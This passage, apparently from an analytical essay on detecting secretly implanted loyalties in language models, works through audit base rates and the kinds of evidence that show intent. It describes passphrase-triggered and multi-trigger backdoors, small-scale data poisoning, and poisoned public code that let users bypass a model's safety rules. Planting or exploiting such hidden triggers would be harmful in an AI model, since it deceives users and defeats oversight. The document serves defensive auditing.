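An 80% detection rate is also generous, since *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that detection stayed low even when auditors knew the principal. With 10% detection and an f of 2%, a flag would mean a 4.8% chance of an implant, and a clean result would lower the chance only from 1% to 0.92%. If f were 20%, a flag would be evidence against an implant, because the audit would flag models without an implant more often than models with one.

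The calculation so far puts every model without an implant in one group, which hides the hardest problem. Some of those models really do favour the principal, by accident. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of models have an implant, 20% favour the principal unintentionally and 79% don't favour it at all. The audit measures favouritism, so it flags 80% of both partial groups and 2% of the neutral one. The share of all models that it flags is

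0.80 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.79 = 0.1838

A flagged model then has a 91% chance of favouring the principal and a 4.4% chance of having an implant. Even if the audit never flagged a neutral model, the chance of an implant would rise only to 1 in 21, or 4.8%, because accidental favouritism would still be twenty times as common as implants. To do better, the auditor needs evidence that is more likely if someone planted the behaviour than if it arose by accident.

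### Evidence of intent

A few kinds of behaviour can be evidence that someone implanted a loyalty deliberately. *AI Integrity* describes backdoors that respond to a passphrase, such as a random string or an odd variable name, and others that need several triggers at once, so that they stay dormant while the developer tests the model. If a model praised a company only after seeing a meaningless 20-character string, it probably wouldn't have learned to do so from web pages. But a broad loyalty has no such trigger, and outsiders would have little chance of guessing a passphrase. In most cases, the evidence has to come from the people who trained the model and the records they kept.

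| Evidence | What would suggest an implant | What would suggest an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples that someone wrote or selected in order to favour the principal | Favourable web pages collected along with everything else |
| Code and change records | A reward or filter that singles out the principal, especially one that skipped review | A general reward that happened to help the principal |
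| Insider testimony | A first-hand account whose details match the records | A plausible account of a mistake, also matching the records |
| Concealment | Deleted logs, or training that punishes the model for admitting the preference | Secrecy that covers the developer's whole business |

Training data is the most useful of these when auditors can get it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples, and recommends this as the main defence. But there may be few samples to find. According to *AI Integrity*, Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. Poisoned samples may also look harmless, like the lists of numbers that gave one of the model organisms in the first section its preference for cats. An auditor who finds a cluster of flattering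 documents still has to learn who put them there, because companies routinely publish praise of themselves for human readers.

Change records can help show whether a divergence was deliberate, and they can also clear a developer. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for a playful personality, a mundane and convincing explanation. After Grok's "white genocide" replies, xAI reported that someone had altered the prompt without authorisation, which is much stronger evidence of intent than the replies themselves. *AI Integrity* recommends tamper-proof logs and auditable records of the data a developer used and its sources. Without them, an insider who planted a loyalty might be able to erase the evidence, and an unfairly accused developer might have no way to show its innocence.

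Testimony can explain why someone made a change, which logs often don't record. An engineer might know that a vague entry such as "adjust data mix" refers to a change an executive requested. But an insider may have a grudge or have seen only part of the process, so auditors should check the account against dated records. Concealment is harder to interpret. Nearly every developer of closed models hides its training data, so that secrecy isn't evidence of an implanted loyalty. Hiding one change from colleagues who would normally review it is much more suspicious.

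The person responsible may not work for the developer. *AI Integrity* recounts that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek trained R1 on it, which let users bypass the model's safety rules. The bypass worked for anyone who knew the trick, so it was not a loyalty, but an outsider could try to plant a preference for a company in the same way. The developer's records would then show only that it had collected public code, and the evidence of intent would be with whoever wrote the text.

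The NSA, CISA and FBI relied on evidence of conduct when they accused Chinese developers of distillation. They describe proxies that got around geographic restrictions, subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and traffic spread over several providers so that no single provider would notice. This is evidence of deliberate concealment, which a similarity score between two models couldn't provide. The agencies are more cautious about the government's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. An auditor who suspects a government of ordering a loyalty should also distinguish awareness from direction.

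### Whether the auditor has to prove intent

A secret loyalty is, by definition, one that someone caused on purpose, so an auditor who uses the term for an accident makes a false accusation. Intent also affects what the developer should do next. After an accident, it can correct the data and retrain. After an implant, it has to find the person responsible, check every other model that person could reach, and work out whether the attacker can get in again. Dropping intent from the definition would also make the term much less informative, because models often favour their makers. Finke and Casper found significant partiality at four of the seven companies they studied.

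The opposing argument is that favouritism harms users whether or not anyone planned it. A ministry that takes advice from a model biased towards a foreign supplier may overpay either way. Requiring proof of intent would also reward good concealment, since the suspected party usually holds the records.

A buyer can switch models without proving that anyone deliberately implanted a loyalty. If an implant would cost 100 times as much as switching, then switching makes sense once the chance of an implant exceeds 1%, provided that the replacement is safe. The 4.4% in the invented example would be enough. A regulator could likewise require a developer to disclose or explain a measured preference without first proving where it came from. The regulator would need to set a minimum size for the preference and require matched controls, so that rivals couldn't file complaints about every model's harmless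 quirks.

Some proposals require no measurement. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that a congressional investigation recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A rule based on origin would be quick to apply and would cover loyalties that no audit could find, but it would also exclude models that show little favouritism. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered "Yes" when Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights. The rule also wouldn't apply to an American model that favoured its owner.

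It would also be hard to enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Inspectors would need the ancestry tests that researchers tried on Pangu and Qwen. They would also have to decide how to treat modified versions of a model. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, though the original model's lean could still reappear. An American company that sold such a version might pass on a preference it had tried to remove.

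Favouritism is therefore enough reason to decide against buying a model or to demand an explanation, but accusing a named person or company requires evidence of intent.

### How official evaluations word their findings

CAISI's published findings on political content mostly describe what models do. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models "advance" Chinese Communist Party narratives and "echoed" more of the misleading ones than the American reference models did. This is a claim of divergence and favouritism. Either verb could describe a model that picked up the narratives from its training text, although "advance" sounds a little more purposeful.

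In December 2025, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking "highly censored in Chinese". The evidence was a "CCP alignment score", the average share of party talking points that a model agrees with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. The word "censored" suggests that someone is withholding information, but the score measures agreement, and a model can agree with talking points without withholding information. Ozerov found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused political questions and often endorsed official positions instead. It would be closer to what CAISI measured to say that Kimi agrees with more party talking points in Chinese than in English.

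CAISI hedges more in later work on other subjects. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and "appears potentially more robust" against some attacks than other Chinese open models. The assessment has no section on censorship or favouritism, and CAISI's page on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, so neither is evidence that those models are free of political bias.

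Congressional committees have gone further. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) states that DeepSeek's model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". This combines claims of favouritism and concealment with a reason for them. The reason is plausible, since China's content rules require something of the kind. But those rules are public, so "covertly" can be fair only in the sense that the model doesn't tell users when it is following them. By November 2026 the wording was milder, with the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report finding that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which asserts only a possible divergence.

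CAISI, now called CAISSI, also has a mandate to look for hidden behaviour. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre will assess "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but this item covers only the AI systems of America's adversaries. It would not cover an American company's model that secretly served the company's chief executive.
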